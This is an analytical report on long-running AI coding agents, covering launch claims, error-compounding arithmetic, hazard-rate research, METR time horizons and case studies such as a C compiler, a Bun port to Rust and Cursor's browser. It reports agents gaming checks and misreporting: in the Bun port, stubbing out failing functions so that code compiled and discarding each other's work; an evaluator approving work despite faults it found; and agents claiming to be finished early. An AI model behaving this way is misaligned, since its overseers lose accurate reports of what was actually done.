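| Three agents, game maker | Opus 4.5 | 6 hours | $200 | Playable game, with a wall too high to jump over |
| Simplified three agents, music program | Opus 4.6 | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 | Working basic program, far from professional |

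The same model ran for 20 minutes in one set-up and six hours in another. A company could therefore announce a longer run by changing the set-up, without training anything.

The longer run produced a better program, and a working game is a more convincing result than a long running time. But Rajasekaran reports only one run of each kind, and he both built the harness and judged its results. The planner also expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features, including sound effects and an AI level designer, so some of the six hours were spent on features the request didn't mention.

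The comparison also leaves out that $200 would have paid for about 22 attempts by the single agent. If each attempt had a 10% chance of producing a working game, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one worked. Someone would still have to identify the working game, which is the evaluator's job in the harness. A fair test would give both set-ups the same budget and include an evaluator to choose among the single agent's attempts.

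In the music run, the evaluator's three rounds took 25 of the 230 minutes and cost only $10.39, or 8% of the run's total. In the first round it reported that users couldn't drag audio clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no controls. In the second it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. The generator's program looked impressive, and a person might well have missed these gaps in a short demonstration.

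The evaluator took several rounds of work to reach this level. In early runs it tested superficially, and when it found real faults, it dismissed them as minor and approved the work. Rajasekaran read its logs for judgements he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. Even then, it missed bugs in features deeper in the program. He still found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator criticise its own work.

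He also simplified the harness as the models improved. With Opus 4.6, the generator worked coherently for more than two hours without the job being divided into features, and the evaluator could run only at the end of each build. On jobs the model already handled well alone, the evaluator was an unnecessary expense.

More rounds didn't always improve the result. In a separate experiment on web design, Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds of design and criticism, taking up to four hours. The later designs tended to be better, but he regularly preferred one from the middle to the last.

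### The arithmetic of errors

An undetected mistake can ruin a long run even if the agent does everything else well. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability *p*, that steps fail independently of each other and that the agent can never repair a failure. Then

**chance that *n* steps all succeed = *pⁿ***

If *p* is 0.99, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps. A run of 6,000 steps, which would take about two days at the pace of the everyday sessions, would almost certainly fail. For an even chance over 6,000 steps, *p* has to be about 0.99988, or roughly one failure in 8,700 steps.

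Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how many steps a model can take before its chance of complete success falls to a chosen level *s*:

**number of steps = ln *s* ÷ ln *p***

They conclude from it that benchmarks of short tasks can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that a model can complete is growing quickly. Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.995 looks like a trivial gain on a test of single steps, but it doubles the number of steps that a model has even odds of completing, from 69 to 138. At 0.999 the number is 693.

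Real agents repair many of their mistakes. A coding agent that makes a typing error usually gets an error message on the next pass and fixes it. The formula is more realistic if a "failure" means only a mistake that nobody notices in time. Under that definition, *p* is much higher than the share of steps that go right the first time.

### Does the risk change as a task goes on?

The formula also assumes that every step is equally risky. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this was roughly true of the agents METR had tested, when task length is measured by how long a human would take. If an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of human time, its success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer. Its half-life is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

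An agent with a half-life of two hours would complete half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and one in sixteen eight-hour tasks. Whenever the length of the task doubles, the success rate is squared. So an agent with a 50% chance of getting through one day's work has only a 25% chance of getting through two days' work.

Under this model, an agent is highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than those it completes half the time. The tasks it completes 80% of the time are about a third as long, those it completes 90% of the time are a seventh as long, and those it completes 99% of the time are a seventieth as long. An agent that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

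Ord found that this curve, with one adjustable number, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has two. Given Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% success rate on 59-minute tasks, Ord's model predicts 80% success on 19-minute tasks. METR's estimate of the task length for 80% success was 15 minutes. Ord thought the fit was indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, that failing one part fails the whole task, and that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He presented this as suggestive and called for a proper statistical comparison.

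People did better than the model predicts. They succeeded about 50% of the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time on tasks of 12 hours. (Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but his rule of squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives about 0.4%, a wider gap.) People may be better at correcting their mistakes. Ord also pointed out that the data mix people of different abilities, and a mixture can look better on long tasks even if each person's risk of failure is constant.

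In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents' risk of failure probably isn't constant but falls as a task continues. The new evidence came from fitting a more flexible curve, with an extra number for how the risk changes. This number is 1 if the risk is constant and lower if the risk falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that these fits gave values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people.

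If an agent completes half of its tasks at a given length, a value of 0.7 would give it a 16% chance of completing a task four times that length, compared with 6% under constant risk. Its chance on a task a quarter of that length would be lower, at 77% instead of 84%.

Zhao argues that curves of this kind can't show that the risk of failure falls within a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and that the risk stays constant during each task. The average success rate would be 72% on one-hour tasks and 29% on eight-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant risk, it would fall from 72% to 7%. The agent seems to become steadier on long tasks only because nearly all its successes on them come from the easy group. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

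Zhao instead suggests looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk of failure is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task, so both short runs should succeed as often as the long one does. If the risk rises during a task, two short successes should be more common than one long success, because the short runs avoid the riskier second hour. If the risk falls, two short successes should be less common.

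Zhao applied this to METR's two public sets of runs, which partly overlap. None of the main analyses clearly showed falling risk for any model. In the older set, the risk seemed to rise for all five of the strongest models. In the newer set, it seemed to rise for nine of the ten strongest. When Zhao used only the newer set's tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, it seemed to rise for none of them.

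The finding of rising risk is therefore fragile. It also depends on assumptions that the data can't verify, such as that long tasks aren't drawn from a harder mix than short ones. Zhao adds that a rise could mean that difficulty grows faster than human time. Zhao, the paper's only author, writes that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and code and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The paper's criticism of the curves doesn't depend on any of this, because the example with easy and hard tasks is enough to support it.

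The disagreement affects how impressive a long run is. If the risk of failure falls as a run continues, an agent that has worked well for ten hours is likely to do well for another ten, but if the risk rises, the later hours need the closest supervision. Zhao concludes that settling the disagreement would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

Sinha and colleagues had already run a test on a very simple task. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from -99 to 99. On every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step. But when models couldn't think before answering, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for the best model, which had 32 billion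 parameters.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the history to contain false totals at a rate they chose. When the history had no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more new ones the models made. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and larger models showed it too. A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the way it began, so they tend to follow a history full of mistakes with another mistake.

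Models that think before they answer had stable accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. They also managed far more steps in one go than models that don't. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with a success rate of at least 80%, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If each of GPT-5's steps was equally likely to fail, its accuracy per step was about 99.99%, slightly more than the 6,000-step run needs for a 50% chance of success.

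That result came from a task of looking up and adding small numbers, while a step in a software project can involve choosing a database design. Sinha and colleagues say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for success on real long tasks. But they report that self-conditioning also affects agents on more realistic benchmarks, including one on online shopping.

The self-conditioning results suggest another benefit of compaction and resets. Removing the earlier history reduced self-conditioning in models that don't think first, and a summary that leaves out failed attempts may do the same for an agent. But a summary can also present a wrong conclusion as fact and drop the evidence that would have exposed it. The agent would then make new mistakes because of the old one, even with the failed attempts removed from its history.

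### Checkpoints and imperfect tests

With checkpoints, a failure loses only the work done since the last save. For example, the 6,000 steps could be divided into 120 segments of 50, with a test after each segment. If the work passes, it is saved; otherwise, the agent returns to the last checkpoint and tries again. The figures that follow are illustrative and assume that each step, including those in repeated attempts, has an independent 1% chance of failing.

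A segment of 50 steps, each with a 99% chance of success, succeeds with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If the test catches every failure and the agent retries each failed segment, completing 120 segments takes about 198 attempts on average, or about 65% more work than if none had failed. With retries the run always succeeds eventually, although it would almost never succeed in one go.

No such test exists for most software. Suppose that the test wrongly passes 1% of bad segments. Then

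**share of accepted segments that are sound = 0.605 ÷ (0.605 + 0.395 × 0.01) = 99.35%**

This looks excellent, but the run needs 120 of them. The chance that all 120 are sound is 0.9935¹²⁰, or about 46%. The result depends heavily on how many bad segments the test lets through:

| Bad segments that pass the test | Chance that all 120 accepted segments are sound |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
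| 1% | 46% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 0.05% |

The number of attempts is nearly the same in every row, so runs that end in a sound program take about as long as runs that end in a broken one. If the agent continues for another 120 segments with the 1% test, the chance that everything is sound falls from 46% to 21%.

Testing more often, after every 25 steps, reduces the number of steps wasted on failed attempts but raises the chance of a sound result only to 50%. A better model that halves the risk of each step raises the chance to 71%. Halving the share of bad segments that pass the tests instead has about the same effect, raising it to 68%, and adding tests is usually much cheaper than training a better model.

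The assumption of independent errors is the weakest part of the illustration. Some segments may be too hard for the agent however often it tries, and a restart loop can run for days on one of them. The tests can also share the agent's errors. If one model writes both the code and the tests, and it has misunderstood what the user wanted, the code will pass. In other respects the illustration overstates the risk, since a later test may catch a fault that an earlier one missed, and many faults don't ruin a program.

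Anthropic's agents had a nearly perfect test when they formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow. The evaluator in Rajasekaran's early runs was far less reliable and approved work even after finding faults in it.

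## What people set up and supervised in the documented runs

Rakuten's seven-hour run had a good test from the start because the new vLLM code could be checked against an existing reference method. But Anthropic doesn't explain what the 99.9% accuracy means. It could mean that every number was off by a tenth of a percent, which is probably due to rounding and hardly matters, or that one number in a thousand was badly wrong, which would mean the new code has a bug.

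The word "independently" in the launch announcement can be honest even though the engineer, Kenta Naruse, gave occasional guidance, since people describe a colleague who asks a few questions a day as independent. But how long the model ran unattended depends heavily on when he gave that guidance. If Naruse sent three messages at even intervals, the longest stretch without him was an hour and three quarters, but if he sent all three in the first hour, it was about six hours. Rakuten's own news site carries almost the same text as Anthropic's customer story, so it doesn't settle the timing of his guidance.

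Several runs from 2026 have fuller accounts, mostly by the people who set them up.

### GLM-5.1's two demonstrations

Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, published two demonstrations of GLM-5.1 that are easy to confuse. The database search ran for 655 rounds, and the Linux-style desktop took eight hours.

The score in the database task was the number of queries answered per second, which the model had to raise without losing accuracy. According to The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy*, a standard test run has 50 rounds, and Claude Opus 4.6 held the record with 3,547 queries per second. Z.ai removed the round limit for GLM-5.1 and let the model choose when to submit a new version. Over more than 6,000 tool calls, the model changed its basic approach six times. Around round 90, for example, it switched from searching all the data to searching clusters of similar entries.

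GLM-5.1's final speed was six times the record, but the model had 13 times as many rounds. Its speed after 90 rounds, 6,400 queries per second, is a fairer comparison with Opus 4.6, although 90 rounds is still nearly twice the standard number.

For the desktop, Z.ai gave the model one prompt, with no starter code or further instructions. After each round, the model reviewed its own output and chose what to add or improve. If this description is accurate, the model ran unattended for all eight hours, which is a stronger claim than Rakuten's on that measure.

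The desktop run was weaker because it had no score. In the database search run, a bad change lowers the score, so the model can discard it. When the model builds a web application that looks like a desktop, it can always add another game or settings window, but it has only its own judgment of whether the last addition helped. Z.ai itself lists reliable self-assessment on tasks without clear metrics as an unsolved problem. It also ran all the demonstrations internally, and The Decoder noted at the time that no independent evaluations existed.

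### Tests that people had already written

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude Opus 4.6 agents write a C compiler from scratch in February 2026. A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. Carlini specified that this one should have no outside dependencies, be compatible with GCC (a widely used open-source compiler), support several kinds of processor and be able to build the Linux kernel. He also decided a few points of the design but didn't detail how to implement them.

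Carlini ran each agent in a restart loop, turned off permission prompts and used containers to isolate the agents from the rest of his machine. There was no lead agent. An agent claimed a task by writing a small text file to a shared folder. If a second agent tried to claim the same task, the version-control system forced it to choose another.

Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He found good compiler test suites, wrote scripts to build existing open-source programs, watched for the agents' mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. He thought the tests had to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the model would solve the wrong problem. He also added a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests, because the agents would spend hours running tests if left alone.

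He also changed the set-up during the project. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, and he added automatic tests that blocked such changes. The kernel needed a bigger change. A test suite has hundreds of separate failures to share out, but building the kernel is one large job, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini's solution was to bring in GCC as a reference:

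1. A new harness compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with the agents' compiler and the rest with GCC.
2. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the selected files.
3. If it failed, the harness recompiled some of those files with GCC to narrow down the fault.

Each agent could now work on a different bug in different files. The agents might well have stayed stuck without this work, even though it added no code to the compiler.

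The project took two weeks and cost just under $20,000. Sixteen agents did the work in nearly 2,000 sessions. If all of them had run around the clock, they would have accumulated 5,376 agent-hours, and the average session would have lasted 2.7 hours. The agents generated 140 million tokens, which would take about 830 hours, or 15% of the agent-hours, at the median speed that Zhu and colleagues measured for Claude. They spent the remaining time running tools, waiting or not running at all.

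The 100,000-line compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. Carlini acknowledges that it still relies on GCC for one small part of start-up on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, because that part has to fit in 32 kilobytes and the code it generates takes up more than 60. Its optimised output is also less efficient than GCC's with every optimisation turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but mostly failed, because the fixes kept breaking something else.

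Chris Lattner, who has built several well-known compilers, reviewed the code. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes him as saying it resembles "a competent textbook implementation", on the level of work by a strong undergraduate team. That is high praise for code produced in two weeks for $20,000, though C compilers are among the best-documented programs. The agents had no internet access, but the model had probably seen many compilers in training.

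The Bun port had even more to check against. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, explains that he wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that kept causing crashes. The old program had 535,496 lines, and the agents could consult any of them to see what the new one should do. Bun also had a test suite in TypeScript, which works whatever language Bun itself is written in. On one operating system, the suite makes 1.39 million checks in 60,624 tests. (Sumner created Bun and now works at Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025, so he is reporting on his employer's model, an early version of Fable 5.)

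Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents then wrote a second reference file on how long each piece of data has to stay in memory. Sumner read both documents and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

About 50 workflows ran over the next 11 days, with up to 64 agents at a time. In a typical workflow, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied their corrections. The reviewers saw the change but not the writer's reasoning, so it couldn't influence their judgment.

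Sumner had to step in within minutes. The agents shared a folder, and about two minutes into the full run they began to hide, restore and discard unsaved changes, including each other's work. He had Claude rewrite the workflow to forbid the commands responsible. Later he asked for code that would compile, and agents made it compile by replacing the functions that had errors with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped after a few hours. The machine also ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

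For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the output and had Claude edit the loops when something went wrong. His hourly record of commits (saved changes) suggests the agents also worked for long stretches without him. They made 884 commits between 1 and 5 a.m. on 6 May, although he may have been awake. The record doesn't include his messages, so the longest unattended stretch is unclear, as it is for Rakuten.

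By the end, the whole test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. Sumner puts the cost at about $165,000 at list prices and guesses that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, or roughly 6,000 working hours. His own 11 days come to 176 hours, even at 16 hours a day. That total excludes the work after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review, and the Rust version was still a preview nearly two months later. Bun wouldn't otherwise have paid for the 6,000 hours, since Sumner says the team would never have done the port by hand.

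The port introduced 19 known regressions (things that used to work and then broke), all since fixed. In one, the new code contained a placeholder value, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. It was never replaced, so the number of file names Bun could store fell from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. The error got past more than a million checks and two reviewers for each change.

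Sumner wrote that Claude Code had run on the Rust version since June. Willison (2026) searched his own copy of Claude Code and found Bun 1.4.0, when the newest public release was 1.3.14. This outside evidence confirms that Anthropic ships the new version to customers, which is a harder test than a demonstration but not an inspection of the code.

In *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor*, OpenAI describes a 12-hour run in which Codex rewrote Bazel Diff, a tool that decides which parts of a project to build, from Kotlin to Rust. The aim was complete compatibility with the Kotlin version, so the agent had an existing program to match.

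### Building something new

OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes how one of the company's developers gave GPT-5.3-Codex an empty folder and full access, and asked it to build from scratch a design tool, a program for laying out an app's screens. The model ran for about 25 hours and produced about 30,000 lines of code.

The folder may have been empty, but the developer had prepared the job carefully. He used four text files:

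- The specification listed the goals, the things to leave out, the hard limits and what had to work before the job was done.
- The plan divided the job into milestones, each with its own checks.
- The runbook told the agent to follow the plan, keep changes small and fix any failure before moving on.
- The status file recorded progress and decisions, so that he could leave for hours and still follow what had happened.

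The agent at least helped write the plan, because the opening prompt asked it to produce one from the specification. It had no independent test suite, so it checked each milestone with its own tests, code-style checks and trial builds.

OpenAI calls the run "uninterrupted", which most naturally means that the developer sent no messages, though it could also describe a run that he steered without stopping. OpenAI's post reports 13 million tokens but no price. At the median Codex speed in Zhu's data, a single agent generating without a pause would write only about three million tokens in 25 hours, so most of the 13 million were probably text that the model read. The developer said the result wasn't perfect or ready for production, and anyone can check this in the code OpenAI put online.

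Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, reports that Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding-tools company Cursor, announced a web browser that "kind of works", built by agents that had run for a week without human intervention. The agents used GPT-5.2.

The claim about intervention is well supported. Wilson Lin, the engineer behind the browser, said in *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026) that once a run starts, people can stop it but can't steer it. None of the other accounts is as clear about unattended time.

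But Lin had been working on the browser since November, and the week came after several failed designs. Lin, in *Towards self-driving codebases*, goes through them:

- He asked a single agent for a plan and kept telling it to continue. It lost track of the job and often declared success far too early.
- He gave 20 agents equal status and a shared file for claiming tasks. They spent most of their time waiting for access and got through as much work as one to three agents.
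- He separated planning, management, coding and judging. The slowest worker held everyone up, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems.
- He combined planning and management in one agent. It paused at random, did the workers' jobs itself and claimed to have finished early.

In the version that worked, planners divide up the job but write no code, and each worker completes one task in its own copy of the project, with no information about the rest.

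Lin also rewrote the instructions between runs. When he told the agents to implement the web's official standards, they spent their time on features that few websites use. They balanced speed against other goals only after he explicitly asked them to and enforced time limits. The planners produced far more ambitious plans when he asked for "20-100 tasks" than when he asked for "many". The first version of the browser had a design that could never have grown into a full browser, which Lin blamed on his own specification.

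Lin put the official standards for HTML, CSS and JavaScript in the project folder as references for the agents. The agents could also compare screenshots of their pages with images of the correct result, and the Rust compiler caught many errors before anyone ran the program.

*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, describes hundreds of agents and more than a million lines of code, but in the interview he gave a peak of about 2,000 agents. The Decoder counts more than three million lines. Cursor hasn't given a price, only "trillions of tokens". Tokens in the Bun port cost about $2.10 per million on average, and most of them were cheap rereading of stored text. At that rate, each trillion would cost $2.1 million. GPT-5.2 was probably much cheaper than Fable 5, but the browser must still have cost far more than Carlini's compiler.

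### What outsiders found in the browser

The browser received the harshest scrutiny of these projects. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026), published within days of the announcement, reported that Cursor had merged recent changes while its automated tests were failing. Its author checked about 100 commits and found none that compiled cleanly.

Lin says he allowed errors on purpose. When he required every commit to be correct, a single typo could halt the whole system because many agents would rush to fix it and get in each other's way. When he allowed small errors, other agents usually fixed them soon, and the number of errors stayed low and steady. He added that a project run this way probably needs a separate clean version, which an agent tidies before release.

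This is a reasonable way to run hundreds of agents, and it makes the critic's finding less surprising. At the peak rate of 1,000 commits an hour, 100 commits are six minutes of work, and there may never be a moment when nothing is broken. But visitors download the latest commits, and by Lin's own reasoning someone should have tidied those up before the release. The critic was right to complain about the release, though the finding doesn't show that the browser never worked.

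Three days after the critic's post, Willison (2026) published *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a comment on Lin's post of the same name. He had tried the browser himself and found that Google's home page looked mostly correct, but the buttons were unstyled and a huge plus sign floated near one of them. He had predicted that somebody would build a browser mostly with AI by 2029, and he thought he might have been off by three years.

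The critics also had a point about "from scratch", because the agents had brought in existing libraries, including Taffy, which does part of the page layout, a central job of any browser. Lin replied that he had never told the agents which parts to write themselves. One agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine rather than wait for the one other agents were still building. A later run had a list of forbidden libraries, which Lin says solved the problem.

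The most serious finding is the poor quality of the code. The Software Improvement Group, which rates software, placed the browser in the bottom 5% of the systems it has evaluated, and The Decoder describes the code as nearly unmaintainable. Cursor says it never meant anyone to use the browser, and one of its engineers told Goldman that he "wouldn't download it and delete Chrome today". That's a fair defence of an experiment, but a company would probably have to rewrite what the week of unattended work produced before relying on it.

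Lin reports one counterexample from a later run, in which agents badly broke the code by splitting it into many separate parts, then got it working again within a few days. Messy code will matter less if future agents can do this routinely, but so far this is Cursor's own account of one case.

### What the runs have in common

| Run | Written beforehand | Test or reference available | What people did after the start | Cost |
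|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rakuten, 7 hours | An engineer's request | Reference method | "Occasional guidance" | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5.1 database, 655 rounds | Benchmark task | Queries per second | Nothing reported | Not disclosed |
| GLM-5.1 desktop, 8 hours | One prompt | None | Nothing, according to Z.ai | Not disclosed |
| C compiler, 2 weeks | Specification | Test suites and GCC | Added tests and a new harness | Just under $20,000 |
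| Codex design tool, 25 hours | Specification, plan and runbook | The agent's own tests | Nothing reported | 13 million tokens |
| Cursor browser, about a week | Instructions | Web standards and sample images | Nothing | Trillions of tokens |
| Bun port, 11 days | Two guides | Old program and 60,000 tests | Watched and edited the loops | About $165,000 |

Nearly every run had a way to check whether the work was correct without relying on the agent's opinion. The exceptions were the GLM-5.1 desktop and the Codex design tool, which are also the hardest results to judge. The compiler and the port could use tests that people had built up over years, and the $20,000 and $165,000 figures don't include the cost of writing those tests.

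People also set permissions in advance, because an agent that stops to ask before each command can't work through the night. Carlini turned off the permission requests, and OpenAI's developer gave the agent full access. Carlini ran the agents in containers to limit what they could damage outside the project, but one agent still accidentally killed its own loop with a command meant to end other programs.

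People also changed the harness when the agents failed. Sumner and Carlini did this during their projects, and Lin did it between runs. Only Lin's method avoided interrupting the unattended time, but it took just as much human work. The week in Truell's announcement covers only the successful run, not the earlier attempts.

### Whether preparation makes "autonomous" misleading

These runs involved so much human work that "autonomous" can seem like the wrong word. Carlini's agents got past the kernel only because a researcher thought of a way to divide it up. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Willison (2026) praised Sumner's port as "extremely sophisticated" engineering, and Sumner deserves as much credit for that as the model.

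One could defend the word "autonomous" by pointing out that human contractors also receive specifications and tests. A builder who follows an architect's drawings still does the building. Lin makes a similar comparison when he recommends treating the model like "a brilliant new hire" who doesn't know the company's code or procedures.

The reply works for preparation. Like any worker, the agent needs a specification to know what the customer wants. The tests are harder to judge, because thousands of them show how a program should behave in situations the worker might never have thought of. But a contractor would get the same help from them, so they don't make the agent's work any less its own.

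The reply is much less convincing about what people did after the start. Sumner had to tell the agents to stop throwing away each other's work and explain that an empty function doesn't count as a finished one. A client doesn't normally have to tell contractors either of these things. This was supervision, and Sumner himself credits the port to one engineer "closely monitoring" the agents.

A good contractor who couldn't tell which parts of a browser to build from scratch would ask the client, but Lin's agents made their own choices, and nobody could correct them until the run was over. A vague instruction is very expensive when hundreds of agents work from it for a week.

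The results also depended on the model. Carlini has given the compiler project to every generation of Claude 4 models. Early ones barely produced a working compiler. Opus 4.5 wrote one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 wrote one that could compile Linux. He may have improved the harness along the way, so the model may not explain all of the improvement, but a specification and a set of tests were not enough for the earlier models. The harness matters too, since Lin's 20 agents got only as much done as three would have.

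Anyone deciding whether to try a long run needs to know how much of the preparation they would have to repeat. The harness is the easier part to reuse. Lin reports that his final design has needed no major changes, and Sumner used a Claude Code feature instead of writing his own harness. But Bun's tests are useful only for Bun. A company moving an old, well-tested program to a new language is in a similar position to Sumner. One building a new product is closer to OpenAI's developer with the design tool, and should expect to spend more time judging whether the result is good. Lattner drew a related conclusion from the compiler, that design and stewardship matter more as AI takes over rewriting and translating code.

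"Autonomous" is therefore a fair description of Cursor's weeklong run, though not of the whole project, and it would not suit the Bun port. Rakuten's run is somewhere in between, and "independently" was too strong a word to use without mentioning the guidance.

When Cursor turned its experiment into a product in February 2026, it added a step in which the agent proposes a plan and waits for a person to approve it before starting, because a slightly wrong assumption at the start can make the whole result wrong. Cursor's *Expanding our long-running agents research preview* (2026) reports customer runs of 25 to 52 hours, including one that ended in a change of 151,000 lines. Cursor says its long-running agents produced much larger changes than its other agents and that developers accepted those changes at similar rates, but it doesn't say how long the developers spent reviewing them.

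## How the claims relate to METR's time horizons

Cursor's customers report how long an agent ran, while METR's time horizons are based on how long tasks take people. A 52-hour run is therefore compatible with a two-hour time horizon. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, but it may need ten minutes or a whole day to do so.

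### From test runs to a horizon

METR tests agents on self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can check. It works out a horizon in four steps:

1. It hires skilled people to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.
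2. It makes six independent runs of the agent on each task, with a limit on tokens and time.
3. It scores the runs, and reviewers look for cases in which the agent cheated.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from a task's human time, then finds the human time at which the curve passes 50% or 80%.

The curve is logistic, meaning that it falls in an S shape from nearly 100% on very short tasks to nearly zero on very long ones. One way to write it is

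**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵏ)**

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%.

Suppose METR had only four tasks and an agent got these (invented) results:

| Human time | Successes in six runs | Chance of success on the fitted curve |
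|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 84% |
| 1 hour | 4 | 64% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 36% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 16% |

The best fit has *h* at two hours and *k* at about 0.81. No task in the table took two hours, so the 50% horizon comes from the fitted curve rather than from any one result. The 80% horizon on the same curve is about 22 minutes.

GPT-5's real figures were similar. On METR's original tasks, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. If the risk of failure were constant, as Ord first proposed, the 80% horizon would have been about 44 minutes.

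The choice of curve matters even more at higher reliability. In the invented example, METR's curve would give a 99% horizon of 25 seconds, and Ord's would give nearly two minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. METR's Thomas Kwa wrote in a January 2026 note that measuring them would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones.

A 50% chance of success on two-hour tasks is also an average, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again won't help with the tasks it always fails.

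The calculation does not use the agent's own working time, except for the limit in step 2, so METR warns against reading the horizon as the time an agent can work alone. Kwa describes it as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are usually faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They need to look up fewer things, and they can often write a piece of code in one go, where a person would write some, test it and revise it.

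### The claims beside the measurements

Four launch claims from 2025 are about models that METR measured or close relatives of those models. METR (2026) published the values below in January 2026, when it replaced its original suite of 170 tasks (Time Horizon 1.0) with a suite of 228 (Time Horizon 1.1). The table has no value for GPT-5-Codex, so it shows GPT-5's instead. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

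| Launch claim (elapsed time) | Model METR measured | 50% horizon, suite 1.0 (human time) | 50% horizon, suite 1.1 (human time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4: 7 hours | Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes (44–144) | 101 minutes (58–170) |
| GPT-5-Codex: more than 7 hours | GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 214 minutes (117–480) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5: more than 30 hours | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes (59–252) | None in this release |
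| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: more than 24 hours | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 minutes (81–411) | None in this release |

All six values predate March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%, so GPT-5's 214 minutes might fall to about 170, a small change compared with its interval of 117 to 480 minutes.

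Only METR's original task suite has time horizons for all four models, and these don't track the claimed run lengths. Sonnet 4.5's claimed run was about four times as long as GPT-5-Codex's, but its horizon was 122 minutes and GPT-5's was 138, a difference too small to be meaningful. From Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5, the claimed run length more than quadrupled, while the horizon rose by about 40%.

Opus 4's claimed seven hours are about four times its newer horizon, and Sonnet 4.5's claimed 30 hours are about 15 times its only one. These ratios don't measure how much Anthropic exaggerated or how much a good harness adds. Slower servers would raise them without any change in the work done, and each claim describes one selected run, while the horizon summarises about a thousand runs, including the failures.

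The claim omits how long the job would take a person. Suppose GPT-5-Codex worked four times as fast as a person, so that its seven-hour run did 28 hours of human work. GPT-5's curve on the original suite puts its chance of success on a task that long at about 12%, though this is a rough figure because METR had few tasks of that length. OpenAI could therefore have seen a real success on a task 12 times as long as GPT-5's horizon without the horizon being wrong.

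If the agent instead spent most of the seven hours following wrong paths on a job that a person could finish in 90 minutes, its chance of success on the same curve is nearly 60%. So a seven-hour run could be a remarkable result or an ordinary one.

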